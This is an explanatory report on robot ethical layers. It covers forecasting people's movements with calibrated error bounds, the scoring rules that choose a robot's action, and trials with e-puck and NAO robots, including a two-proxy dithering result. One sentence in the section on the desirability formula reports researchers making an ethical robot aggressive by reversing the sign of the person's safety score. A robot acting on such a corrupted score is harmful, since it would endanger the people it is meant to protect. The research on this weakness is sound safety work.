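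*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates the positions of a person's joints from camera images, without markers, and predicts where the joints will go next so that a robot arm can stop in time. Each prediction uses the last 50 poses. A separate check rejects images unlike those in the training data, because pose estimates from unfamiliar images can be badly wrong. If the check rejected 5 per cent of images and one rejected image made a prediction unusable, the chance of an unusable prediction would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The software therefore fills each gap with the pose it had predicted for that moment, and accepts new predictions again after three good images in a row. On recorded movements, this cut the share of unusable inputs by 24 per cent and increased the average position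 error by 1.9 per cent.

A typical prediction took 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, including about 45 spent checking for unfamiliar inputs. A walking person moves 9 centimetres in that time, so the delay is manageable, although the consequence engine's own cycle would add to it. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) used two small computers on a four-legged robot to handle tracking, prediction and planning. A camera and a laser scanner tracked pedestrians ten times a second. By 2026, a robot could therefore track people and predict their movements without overhead cameras or a laptop. Neither system is designed to recognise arbitrary hazards such as holes.

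### Putting a calibrated bound on the forecast

The Bristol engines used point forecasts. Each simulation predicted one final position for the person, and the layer treated it as correct. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds an error bound to a forecast, however it was made. An engineer collects past forecasts, measures how far each one was from the person's actual position, and uses those errors to draw a circle around the next forecast.

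Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a short derivation in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. If the next error comes from the same conditions as n past errors, it is equally likely to have any rank when all n + 1 are sorted by size, so the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest past error is k/(n + 1). With 99 past errors, an engineer who wants a 90 per cent bound takes the 90th smallest, because 90/100 is 90 per cent. The method makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, and it works for bad predictors as well as good ones, though a bad predictor gets a wider circle.

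*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) measures the error of a forecast much like the e-puck's. A simulated robot balancing on a ball has to avoid moving obstacles, and its software predicts that each obstacle will continue at a constant velocity. The study used 4,000 forecasts from 200 simulated trajectories to calibrate a bound meant to contain 90 per cent of the errors. The bound was 1.7 centimetres at the moment of the forecast, 18 centimetres after 1 second and 61 centimetres after 2.5 seconds. In new simulations, between 89.3 and 91.0 per cent of the errors at each step fell within the bound.

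These bounds can reverse a choice between two actions. Suppose a robot has to get past a walking person and can either cross ahead of her or slow down and pass behind. The gaps in this example are invented, but the error bounds come from *Safe-Ballbot*.

| | Cross ahead | Pass behind |
|---|---|---|
| Time of closest approach | 2.5 s | 1 s |
| Gap in the point forecast | 50 cm | 30 cm |
| 90% error bound at that time | 61 cm | 18 cm |
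| Smallest gap within the bound | None (overlap of 11 cm) | 12 cm |

An engine that used the error bound would choose to pass behind, because that leaves a gap of at least 12 centimetres for any error within the bound. Crossing ahead is safer according to the point forecast, which gives it the larger gap. But its closest approach comes later, when the forecast is much less reliable, and an error within the bound could cause a collision.

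The bound can also change whether the layer intervenes at all. Suppose a person is on course to pass 40 centimetres from the edge of the hole in 2.5 seconds. She is safe in the point forecast whatever the robot does, so under the 2014 rule the robot carries on with its task. But the 61-centimetre circle overlaps the hole. If the engine rates her danger by the worst position in the circle, she is at risk unless the robot stops her earlier, so the rule selects the interception. The robot will then also block many people who would have walked past safely. A wider bound means fewer missed rescues but more of this unnecessary interference, and statistics cannot determine how to balance the two.

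Guo and colleagues built the first kind of reversal into their planner. It generates a preferred path and then checks it separately. The path passes only if, at each of 12 future steps and for every tracked pedestrian, the predicted gap is at least the required clearance plus the error bound for that step. If the path fails, the software applies the same test to a set of fallback movements, such as holding position, slowing down, or braking straight or in a turn, and chooses among those that pass. If none passes, the robot brakes and the software records that it could not certify any action. As the robot moves, the error bounds widen when people turn up outside them and shrink after a run of accurate forecasts.

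In simulated crowds of 4 to 12 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in at least 80 per cent of runs in every setting and collided in at most 10 per cent. Each setting had only ten runs, however, and in a separate comparison with eight pedestrians the same planner collided in 20 per cent. The check had a modest effect, increasing the average closest distance from 52 to 56 centimetres and the journey time from 26.8 to 28.8 seconds. With eight pedestrians coming towards it, a rival planner whose bounds became too wide never reached the goal within the time limit. It took more than 100 seconds on average, against 39 for Guo and colleagues' planner. An ethical layer with bounds that wide would often reject every candidate action.

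### How far the bounds can be trusted

A 90 per cent bound is weak protection when a robot checks its actions all day. At two checks a second, an engine makes 7,200 forecasts an hour for each person, and 720 of them could fall outside the bound. Most of these misses would be harmless, but a safety engineer would want far fewer. Thumm and colleagues set their bound at 99.99 per cent. The region they had to keep clear was still typically 7.6 times smaller than under ISO 13855, a safety standard that assumes any part of the body may move at 2 metres a second in any direction. When they tested the bound on a different person from the one used for calibration, the miss rate was 0.016 per cent instead of the intended 0.01 per cent.

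The *Safe-Ballbot* bound also applies to each step separately. To be 90 per cent sure that an obstacle stays within the circles for all 25 steps of the forecast, an engineer can divide the permitted 10 per cent chance of error among the steps. Each step then needs a 99.6 per cent bound and therefore a larger circle. A longer horizon thus requires larger circles as well as more simulation time. If the *Safe-Ballbot* bound kept growing at its average rate between 1 and 2.5 seconds, it would reach about 2.8 metres at 10 seconds, which is wider than the e-puck's arena. The errors would have been much smaller for the slow e-puck proxy, but not for a walking person.

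The guarantee also no longer holds when people behave differently from those in the calibration data. When the *Safe-Ballbot* obstacles had to stay inside an arena, which made them turn more often, the bound at 2.5 seconds rose from 61 to 72 centimetres. A robot calibrated in a corridor would need new data for a playground. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, found that forecast errors tend to be larger along one direction, so a circle big enough to cover them also blocks free space on either side. Their ellipses, which adapt as errors come in, covered 60 per cent less area than the circles and contained the person's true position more often.

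The most serious difficulty for a robot planning to step into someone's path is that its own action changes what the person does. Forecast errors measured on people walking among other people may be a poor guide to how that person will react to the robot. Huang and colleagues therefore make a plan, simulate how people would respond to it, use those responses to calibrate a bound on forecast error, and then plan again. Forecasts stayed within the bound 93 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a bound calibrated without the robot. But the robot reached its goal no more often, and the same program controlled the people in both the calibration and the test, so real pedestrians could react in ways the method was never tested on.

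A bound on the forecast also doesn't cover sensing errors. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration ignores errors in perception and in the robot's estimate of its own position, and they suggest learned world models as a next step. Their formal guarantee counts any step at which the robot has lost track of a nearby person as a possible failure. The e-puck never lost track of the proxy, because the tracking system always supplied the proxy's position.

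## Scoring the predicted outcomes and choosing an action

When the simulations finish, the ethical layer's action evaluator and safety/ethical logic use the predicted outcomes to choose one action. Both can be very short pieces of code, but they contain most of the layer's ethical rules. Vanderelst and Winfield observe that how a robot reduces many predicted results to a single number determines which ethical rules it follows.

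### The outcome table and the if-then rule

Winfield and colleagues gave these danger scores for the robot and the person at the hole, on their scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Robot | Person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
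| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the 2014 rule outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it outputs the action with the lowest score for the person, regardless of the robot's own scores. Her scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the rule outputs ahead right. If she were beyond help, she would score 10 for every action and count as "equally safe", so the robot would save itself by turning left or standing still.

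The rule uses only the order of the person's scores, so rating the collision 1 or 9 would not have changed the result. This is useful because the numbers are rough. The 2014 paper introduces both the 4 and the 10 with "say", and the slides by Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, label the top of the scale "very dangerous" instead of fatal.

Taken literally, though, the rule has three gaps. A simulator that outputs decimals will rarely give a person exactly the same safety score under every action. If the person's danger is 0.1 when the robot turns left and 0 when it drives into the hole, the second branch applies and the robot chooses the hole. The second branch also doesn't break ties, so if two actions both leave the person at 4, one with the robot at 4 and the other with the robot at 10, the rule outputs both. And if the person is equally safe under every action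 but no action is safe for the robot, the rule outputs nothing.

### Adding the scores with a weight

A common alternative is to add the scores together, with a weight w for how much the person's danger counts:

total danger = robot's score + w × person's score

The action with the lowest total wins. For the hole, the totals are:

| Robot's action | w = 0.5 | w = 2/3 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
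| Ahead left | 5 | 6.7 | 10 | 30 |
| Ahead | 15 | 16.7 | 20 | 40 |
| Ahead right | 6 | 6.7 | 8 | 16 |
| Stand still | 5 | 6.7 | 10 | 30 |

Turning right totals 4 + 4w, and standing still totals 10w. The robot chooses the rescue when 4 + 4w is less than 10w, or when w is greater than 2/3. At exactly 2/3, three of the actions tie.

With a weight of 0.7, the person's safety counts for less than the robot's, but the robot still rescues the person. Someone who watched the rescue could not conclude that the programmers had put people first. They would need to see a rescue that reduced the robot's safety much more than it improved the person's.

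The sum also depends on the sizes of the scores, which the if-then rule ignores. If the engineers rate the collision c for both parties instead of 4, the rescue wins when w is greater than c ÷ (10 − c). That threshold is 0.25 for a collision rated 2, 1.5 for a collision rated 6 and 4 for a collision rated 8. With a weight of 1, the robot therefore chooses the rescue if the engineers rate the collision 4, but not if they rate it 6.

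Some reasonable options never win, whatever weight w the designer gives to the person's harm. Suppose the robot chooses the lowest weighted total from three options, with harm scores for the robot and the person of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). Many people might accept the middle option, in which both come to moderate harm and neither is destroyed or killed. Its total is 6 + 6w. It beats the first option only if w is above 1.5 and the third only if w is below 2/3, so it never wins. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) states the general result for agents that learn from rewards. However the designer varies the weights, the winning options always lie on the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by straight lines between the best options. The option (6, 6) is on the more harmful side of the line from (0, 10) to (10, 0), which passes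 through (5, 5).

### Potential functions on the e-puck

The real e-puck had 30 candidate destinations, so the researchers needed a formula to score them. They used potential functions, which give every point in space a number, like the heights in a landscape where the robot tries to move downhill.

One function pulled the robot towards its goal, depending on the distance remaining. A second, stronger function pulled it towards a person, but only when the simulation showed the person was in danger. The software added the two at each grid point, penalised destinations that would put the robot in the hole, and took account of the danger to everyone else. It added no penalty for getting close to people because the robot's infrared sensors already handled collision avoidance.

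*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the whole calculation as a weighted sum of closeness to the goal, danger to the robot, danger to a person, and closeness to people. The robot therefore computed a sum, although the paper explains the robot's ethics with an if-then rule.

An example with invented weights shows how the parts interact. Each destination's score starts as its distance from the goal in metres. The software adds 5 if the robot falls in, 20 if the person falls in, and twice the robot's distance from a person in danger. It then chooses the destination with the lowest total.

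| Destination | Distance from goal | Robot falls | Person falls | Distance from person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the goal | 0.1 | No | Yes | 0.8 | 21.7 |
| In the hole | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 26.3 |
| Near the person, off her path | 0.7 | No | Yes | 0.3 | 21.3 |
| On her path | 0.9 | No | No | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The robot goes to the point on the person's path. The other terms could not add up to 20 anywhere in the e-puck's arena, so in practice the person's fall works as a veto. Dennis and colleagues note that suitable weights can reproduce vetoes, as the e-puck's did.

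The pull towards the person matters when no destination yet leads to a successful rescue. Without the last row or that pull, the robot would head for its goal, because the goal's total would be 20.1, against 20.7 for the point near the person. With the pull, it moves towards her and may find a rescue on a later pass. This may be why Winfield and colleagues found that the second function wasn't strictly necessary but made the robot react much faster.

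One drawback is that the total combines the robot's progress on its own task with everybody's safety. If an engineer later multiplied the goal term by 50 to make deliveries faster, the point beside the goal would total 26.6 and the point on the person's path 45.2, so the robot would let her fall.

### Strict priority

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the consequence engine with a strict priority ordering, which never adds one party's harm to another's. A programmer supplies a list of parties in order of importance, here the person and then the robot, and a severity for each outcome: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The engine then filters the actions one party at a time:

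1. Add up the severities of each action for the first party on the list.
2. Keep only the actions with the lowest total.
3. Repeat with the next party, using only the actions that remain.

At the hole, the person's filter leaves only "ahead right", so the robot's filter has nothing to remove. If the person were not there, all four actions would pass her filter with a total of 0. "Ahead right" would no longer cause a collision, so the robot's filter would remove only "ahead", which ends in the hole. The controller then picks the remaining action that takes the robot closest to its goal, so progress on the task can break a tie but never outweigh a harm.

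This ordering closes two of the gaps in the if-then rule. When two actions are equally good for the person, the second filter removes the one that is worse for the robot. At least one action always remains, because some action must have the lowest total.

The filter still treats any difference in the person's score as decisive. Suppose a robot is moving along a narrow ledge beside the hole as a person walks past. If it carries on, it will brush her sleeve, which the engineers rate 1. If it swerves, it will fall into the hole.

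| Robot's action | Robot | Person | Strict priority | Total with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on and brush her sleeve | 0 | 1 | Rejected | 3 |
| Swerve into the hole | 10 | 0 | Chosen | 10 |

Under strict priority, the robot lets itself be destroyed rather than brush the person's sleeve. Under a weighted sum, it does this only if w is greater than 10, so with any weight between 2/3 and 10 it carries out the rescue at the hole and also brushes the sleeve to save itself. Dennis and colleagues suggest that it may be acceptable for a robot to move "too close" to someone to avoid its own destruction, but say that their language can't express such an exception.

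Like the other method, the weighted sum always puts the person first if all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the person's score has a weight above 10. The smallest improvement for the person then outweighs the largest loss for the robot. No finite weight guarantees this if scores can take any value between 0 and 10.

A programmer can keep a strict order and still save the robot at the ledge by ranking outcomes instead of parties. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) gives a general form of this method, sorting an agent's values into numbered levels and comparing plans on the highest level first. For example, level 1 might cover serious injury to a person, level 2 the robot's own destruction, and level 3 minor contact with a person. At the hole, the robot chooses the rescue because of level 1. On the ledge, neither action seriously injures anyone, so the robot compares them on level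 2 and carries on.

Strict priority doesn't require a figure for how much harm to a machine would outweigh harm to a person, and many people would object to having one. It is also easier to explain. Bremner and colleagues prefer explicit logical rules because people often struggle to get from a numerical scoring function the kind of justification they would give for their own actions. "Every other action ended with her in the hole" is a better explanation than "8 is less than 10". It is also easier to prove properties of logical rules.

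### Adding up harm to several people

In Dennis and colleagues' engine, the priority list contains types, such as humans and robots. If three people are present, the engine adds their severities together before it filters. The paper's reasons are that one person may suffer several bad outcomes and that the robot should harm as few people as possible.

Choosing the action with the lowest sum minimises total severity, which can differ from minimising the number of people harmed or the worst harm to any one person. For example, a robot might have to choose between standing still while one of three people falls into the hole and pushing through the group, which stops the fall but bumps all three.

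| Robot's action | Sum of severities | People harmed | Worst harm to one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still: one person falls | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Push through: three people bumped | 12 | 3 | 4 |

Minimising the sum of the harms selects standing still, and so does minimising the number of people harmed. Minimising the worst individual harm selects pushing through, as most people probably would. If the group had only two people, the sum would be 8 and an engine using the sum would also push through, so adding a third person who is only bumped changes its decision.

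Raising the severity of a fall from 10 to 100 doesn't remove the problem, because the robot would then choose to stand still once acting meant bumping into 26 people. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether many small harms can ever outweigh one great harm, and a programmer who adds up the harms assumes that they can.

Summing harms also treats people as interchangeable. Moving a harm of 4 from one person to another leaves the total unchanged, even if the second person is a child or someone the robot has already bumped into twice that day. Dennis and colleagues point out that a type may contain only one individual, so a programmer could list a particular patient ahead of everyone else. This would determine which of two people to save, but it explicitly ranks one above the other. Rules and fair sharing of risk are other possible criteria for choosing an action.

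### Turning distance into a safety score

The engine's scores of 0, 4 and 10 treat a near miss as completely safe. In their experiments with NAO humanoids, Vanderelst and Winfield used a score that rises smoothly with distance from danger. If d is the predicted final distance in metres, then:

safety score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The score is one half at a distance of 0.25, and the 10 sets how steeply the curve rises there. A high score is good, the reverse of the 2014 scale.

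| Distance from danger | Safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.08 |
| 15 cm | 0.27 |
| 25 cm | 0.50 |
| 36 cm | 0.75 |
| 50 cm | 0.92 |
| 100 cm | 0.999 |

The software treats a person as safe if her score is above 0.75. The score reaches 0.75 at d = 0.25 + (ln 3) ÷ 10, or about 0.36 metres. Moving ten centimetres changes the score a lot near the midpoint and hardly at all a metre away, which is sensible for a hazard that can hurt people only at close range.

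Vanderelst and Winfield chose the slope and midpoint arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. That is likely in their experiments, where a proxy that wasn't stopped would go all the way to the dangerous table. But the slope would matter for someone predicted to stop 40 centimetres from the table. With a slope of 10, that person scores 0.82 and counts as safe, but with a slope of 5, they score 0.68 and count as in danger.

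The score also depends on where the simulation ends. The NAOs' collision avoidance stopped them half a metre from a table, where the score is 0.92. The simulation left out this stop and placed the proxy at the table itself, where the score is 0.08. If it had modelled the stop, the proxy would have counted as safe on its way to the dangerous table, and the layer would not have triggered a rescue.

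Some recent systems rely on a threshold alone. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), a neural network estimates a risk score from a description of a robot arm's task. If the score is below a set limit, the arm carries out the task; otherwise it moves to a safe pose. This suits an arm that can harm people only by moving, but not a robot that has to move to stop someone from falling into a hole.

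### The desirability formula

Vanderelst and Winfield combine three numbers for each candidate action: the person's safety score, the robot's safety score, and an obedience value. The obedience value is 1 if the action follows an order, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if nobody has given an order. With the sign before the final 0.75 read as multiplication, the desirability of an action is:

- robot's safety + obedience × 0.75, if the person's safety is above 0.75
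- person's safety, if it is 0.75 or below

When the person is safe either way, the formula ranks obedience above self-preservation. An obedient action gains 0.75 and a disobedient one loses 0.75, a difference of 1.5. The term for the robot's own safety can vary by only about 0.92, which is too little to offset that difference.

Vanderelst and Winfield say that the formula lets the robot consider its own safety only if this does not lead to harm or disobedience. A simple case, which is not from their paper, puts that claim to the test. Nobody has given an order, and the robot has two options:

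| | Person's safety | Robot's safety | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person in danger | 0.70 | Any value | 0.70 |
| Make the person safe | Above 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The formula gives the higher score to leaving the person in danger. She would end up about 33 centimetres from the hazard, inside the zone the software treats as dangerous. The 0.40 gap in scores exceeds the 0.2 margin, so the layer would enforce this choice. On this reading, the formula does not always put human safety first.

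The fault arises because the formula compares one option's score for the person's safety with the other option's score for the robot's safety, as if both measured the same thing. Whenever the robot's score in the rescue is lower than the endangered person's score without a rescue, the formula ranks the rescue lower.

The proxy walking to the dangerous table scored 0.08, the lowest the curve can give. No robot score could be lower, so such tests could not reveal the fault, which appears only when the person would end up near the hazard without reaching it.

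How the last sign is read matters, because the rescue would still lose at −0.45 if 0.75 were subtracted but would win at 1.05 if it were added. One of the paper's experimental results also counts against multiplication. In that experiment, the proxy walks to the dangerous table while ordering the robot to the safe one. A rescue disregards the order, so its desirability is at most 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while obeying scores 0.08. The gap of at most 0.17 is too small for the layer to enforce the rescue, yet Vanderelst and Winfield report that the robot carried it out. Either the program differed from the printed formula, or the 0.75 should be added.

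The formula in Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier version does not have this problem. If nobody has given an order and the person is safe, it adds the two safety scores; otherwise it uses the person's score alone. In the test case, the rescue scores more than 1.05 (0.75 + 0.30), which beats 0.70. When there is no order, an option that makes the person safe always beats one that leaves her in danger, because the first always scores above 0.75 and the second never does.

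Even this version can trade some of the person's safety for the robot's when choosing among options that count as safe. An action that leaves the person at 0.76 and the robot at 0.99 scores 1.75, while one that leaves the person at 0.99 and the robot at 0.50 scores 1.49. The robot would choose the first action, protecting itself but leaving the person 37 centimetres from the hazard instead of 71. To avoid this, an engineer could compare the person's scores first and use the robot's only to break near-ties.

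All of these formulas produce a single number, which makes them easy to corrupt. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) made a robot aggressive by reversing the sign of the person's score.

### The margin against dithering

A layer that repeats its evaluation every second may choose a different action each time. The e-puck did this when two people headed for the hole at once. The engine gave neither priority, and in one run the robot tried to save both and reached neither in time. In their slides, Winfield and colleagues attribute this to the robot having no memory of its earlier decisions. They add that sticking to the first decision would be "just as bad". A robot that did so might keep chasing someone who had already turned away while the other person fell in.

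The NAO layer relies on its 0.2 margin instead. The safety curve is steepest near its midpoint, where it rises by 0.025 per centimetre, so a difference of 0.2 there corresponds to about 8 centimetres. Between scores of 0.75 and 0.95, the same difference corresponds to about 18 centimetres. The margin therefore filters out larger position errors where the person is already fairly safe.

The published rule compares the best option with the next best, so the robot can fail to intervene when the two have similar scores. Suppose a person is walking into danger and the robot could intercept her at either of two points, with desirabilities of 0.92 and 0.85, while carrying on with its task scores 0.08. Because the two rescues are only 0.07 apart, the layer enforces neither and the robot carries on with its task. It would have intervened if only one rescue had been available.

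In the earlier version, the layer compares the highest score with the lowest. The difference is 0.84, so the layer enforces the higher-scoring rescue. But if small errors reverse the ranking of the two rescues on the next pass, the robot changes direction, because the margin doesn't favor its current course.

It would be better to compare each option with the action already under way. The robot would leave its task for the first rescue, because 0.92 is far above 0.08. It would then switch to the second only if its score became at least 0.2 higher. With two people in equal danger, the robot would need some arbitrary way to choose whom to rescue first, but would then continue that rescue unless the situation changed substantially.

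### Choosing the numbers and testing them

Engineers can choose a weight by working backwards from decisions that people accept. *Ethics2vec* (2025) relies on the similar idea that if someone endorses an agent's decisions, those decisions must be the best ones under some weighting of that person's own criteria. Each endorsed decision then limits the possible weights. Engineers should collect the decisions before anyone proposes a weight and include the people who will live or work with the robot.

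Suppose reviewers judge four cases on the 2014 danger scale, with verdicts invented for this example. The numbers in brackets are the scores for the robot and the person.

| Choice | Verdict | Limit on w |
|---|---|---|
| Bump into her (4, 4) or let her fall (0, 10) | Bump into her | Above 0.67 |
| Robot falls (10, 0) or collides with her (0, 4) | Robot falls | Above 2.5 |
| Robot hits a wall (4, 0) or startles her (0, 1) | Startle her | Below 4 |
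| Robot falls (10, 0) or brushes her sleeve (0, 1) | Brush her sleeve | Below 10 |

Any weight between 2.5 and 4 fits all four verdicts. If a fifth verdict required a weight below 2, no single weight would fit all five, and the engineers would have to change the scores or use a different kind of rule. They would face the same problem if reviewers chose a compromise like the (6, 6) option, because no weight can select it. The assumption behind *Ethics2vec* fails in such cases.

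The next step is to change the scores slightly and see which decisions change. With w = 3, the robot still makes the rescue at the hole until the collision is rated 7.5, so that decision is robust. The second decision is fragile, because a collision rated 4 counts for 12 against the robot's 10, but one rated 3 counts for only 9, and the robot would then hit the person to save itself. With a weight of 3.5, the robot would still avoid the person at a rating of 3, by 10.5 to 10. If a decision depends on a single point on a rough scale, the reviewers should look at that case again.

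The set of test situations matters as much as the weight. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) proves that if a learning agent has at least one ethical way to behave, some weight guarantees that its highest-scoring behaviour is ethical. But the weight needed depends on where the agent starts. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calculates it for a simulated agent balancing reaching a goal against duties such as rescuing drowning people. A weight of 0.53 was enough from the normal starting position, but covering every possible position took a weight of 3.56, so engineers who tested only from the normal start would have chosen a weight almost seven times too small. The hardest case was an agent about to reach its goal that had to turn back for a rescue.

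Thresholds are easier to discuss in physical units. Reviewers can say whether 36 centimetres from a hot stove is far enough for a toddler, but a score of 0.75 means little to them. Engineers should test cases where a person is just inside or just outside the limit, and check how the controller behaves when its forecast is uncertain.

Suppose a person is equally likely to stop at the hazard or a metre from it. Her average distance is 50 centimetres, which scores 0.92, so she counts as safe. But the average of her two possible scores is 0.54, which counts as dangerous. Scoring the average position and averaging the scores can give different results because the scoring curve is not a straight line, as *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* explains for scoring functions in general. A layer that scores only the average position would miss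 an even chance of serious harm, so it should score each possible outcome and then combine the scores.

Engineers can test an ordering, which has no weights to adjust, by swapping two neighbouring items and seeing which decisions change. If no decisions change, either the order of those two items doesn't matter or the tests contain no conflict between them. With a small number of options, software can check every combination. Dennis and Fisher describe such a check for an uncrewed aircraft that ranked four ethical concerns when choosing an emergency landing. They tested the ranking against every combination of available landing plans and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if it had no empty field available.

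## Testing the layer on physical robots

A scoring rule that works in theory can still fail on a physical robot because wheels slip, position data arrive late, and the person keeps moving while the engine runs its simulations. The Bristol researchers tested their layers on two kinds of robot. Results ranged from a rescue in every run to runs in which the robot saved nobody because it kept changing direction.

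### The e-puck and the hole

Winfield and colleagues used a 220 by 180 centimetre arena with a 60 by 60 centimetre virtual hole. Only the ethical robot had data on the hole, so the proxy human drove straight ahead and turned only to avoid obstacles.

The researchers first ran the ethical robot alone, with the hole between it and its goal. Its goal-seeking formula would have driven it into the hole, but with the engine running it went round every time. These runs also showed the path the robot takes when nobody needs help.

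They then added one proxy human heading for the hole. The robot set off on the same path as before, left it when the engine predicted a fall, and returned to it afterwards. In a typical run, the engine detected the danger after 4 seconds, and the robot intercepted the proxy at 5.6 seconds and reached its own goal at 14.8 seconds. The robot rescued the proxy in every run, although the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

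The proxy turned away when the ethical robot came close, so the two robots did not have to touch. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, confirms that the danger score of 4 for a "collision" stood for this avoidance manoeuvre. The trial therefore tested whether the robot would get in someone's way, but not whether it could safely bump into them.

### Two proxies in equal danger

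Winfield wrote on Robohub that the group wanted to report more than "we built it and it works just fine". They added a second proxy, placed both at the same distance from the hole, and pointed both towards it. Over 33 runs, the robot did much worse:

| Proxies rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

The robot rescued at least one proxy in 19 runs, or about 58 per cent. In total it saved 22 of the 66 proxies. Videos of the failed runs showed that the robot had enough time to save one proxy but dithered, starting towards one, then turning towards the other, and reaching neither.

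The cause was that the engine had no memory of its earlier decisions. In one run that the paper shows frame by frame, the engine had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, and the robot had missed its chance by 10.5 seconds. The engine made about ten decisions in that time. When two rescues have almost equal scores, a tiny change in position can reverse their order. Each reversal wastes the time the robot spent going one way and the time it needs to come back.

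Noise sometimes prevented this. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine predicted one proxy's fall before the other's. For at least one cycle, only one proxy appeared to be in danger, and the robot set off towards it. That head start was sometimes enough to rescue it. The robot then had only one proxy left to rescue, but less time to do it, and in three runs it reached that proxy too.

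The 58 per cent therefore partly reflects imprecision in the laboratory setup, and more precise starting positions would probably have lowered it. It is also a rough figure, since 33 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41 to 73 per cent.

Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a tie-break, but left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to decide whether a child comes before an adult, but a weaker reason not to commit to one of two identical proxies, because hardly any ethical theory prefers saving nobody to saving one person at random. A robot that always went to the left-hand proxy, and was as reliable as the robot in the one-proxy trial, would have saved at least 33 of the 66 proxies.

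### Ranking three priorities on humanoids

The group next moved to NAO humanoids. In a blog post, Winfield (2015) explained that NAOs are better suited to research on human-robot interaction and can speak and gesture, although the early trials used them only to block the proxy's path. The NAO has so little in common with the earlier robot that Dieter Vanderelst rebuilt the consequence engine from scratch.

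Vanderelst and Winfield designed four experiments to find out how the robot ranked its own safety, obedience and the proxy's safety. They varied which of the two tables, A or B, was dangerous.

| Experiment | Dangerous table | Proxy | Order to the robot | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | B | Stands still | None | Abandoned its default goal, B, and went to A |
| 2. Obedience | B | Stands still | Go to B | Went to B |
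| 3. Human safety | A | Walks to A | None | Stopped the proxy, then went to B |
| 4. Human safety and obedience | A | Walks to A | Go to B | Stopped the proxy, then went to B |

(One sentence in the paper calls B the safe table in experiment 1, but the figure shows that A was safe.)

Experiments 1 and 2 differ only in the order given to the robot, so that order must be why it walked into danger. Obedience therefore ranks above self-preservation. In experiment 3, the robot went closer to the dangerous table than the proxy did, which means the proxy's safety ranks above the robot's own. Experiment 4 adds an order to experiment 3, and the robot obeyed only after stopping the proxy, so the proxy's safety also ranks above obedience. The researchers used the same software throughout instead of tuning it to each experiment.

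The evidence is thin, however. The published plots trace five trials per experiment, or about twenty in all. The proxy also walked towards danger whenever it walked, so a robot programmed to block anybody who moved would have passed all four experiments. A fifth experiment, in which the proxy walked to the safe table, would have ruled this out. The e-puck trials come slightly closer to ruling it out, because that robot left the proxy alone once the proxy had turned away from the hole.

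Bremner and colleagues later repeated the four experiments on NAOs with explicit logical rules in place of the scoring formula. They made the last experiment harder by having the proxy order the robot to the dangerous table. The robot stopped the proxy first and then walked into danger as ordered. For each experiment, they report one demonstration run, which they describe as representative of several.

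In Bremner and colleagues' rescue runs, the simulation's estimates of the robots' walking times were inaccurate, so the ethical robot approached the proxy from the side instead of meeting it on its path. It still arrived in time because it replanned frequently. In a fifth experiment, the researchers added a rule that favoured interception points the robot would reach well before the proxy. The robot then met the proxy on its path, but much closer to the danger. Waiting further along the path protects against timing errors but leaves less room for a second attempt. The researchers also reduced the distance at which a robot counted as in danger from 1 metre to 50 centimetres. This lowered the layer's planning threshold, which includes a margin for simulation errors, from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, so the new rule may not fully explain why the robots met closer to the danger.

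In both sets of NAO trials, the robot headed for its own goal once the proxy had stopped, but a person who stops to let a robot pass will probably start walking again.

### Crossing a busy corridor

Blum and colleagues tested prediction without any ethical rule. An e-puck had to travel 2 metres along a corridor 1 metre wide while five others wandered there. The researchers compared two controllers. The reactive one drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. The other used a consequence engine to avoid any action that would bring another robot within 22 centimetres.

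The safety measure was the danger ratio, the share of the journey during which another robot was inside that distance. Each controller made 54 runs on physical robots and 88 in simulation. The researchers tested both controllers from the same starting positions and swapped the physical robots between roles so that one good or bad machine could not distort the results.

| Average | Physical, reactive | Physical, engine | Simulated, reactive | Simulated, engine |
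|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ratio | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

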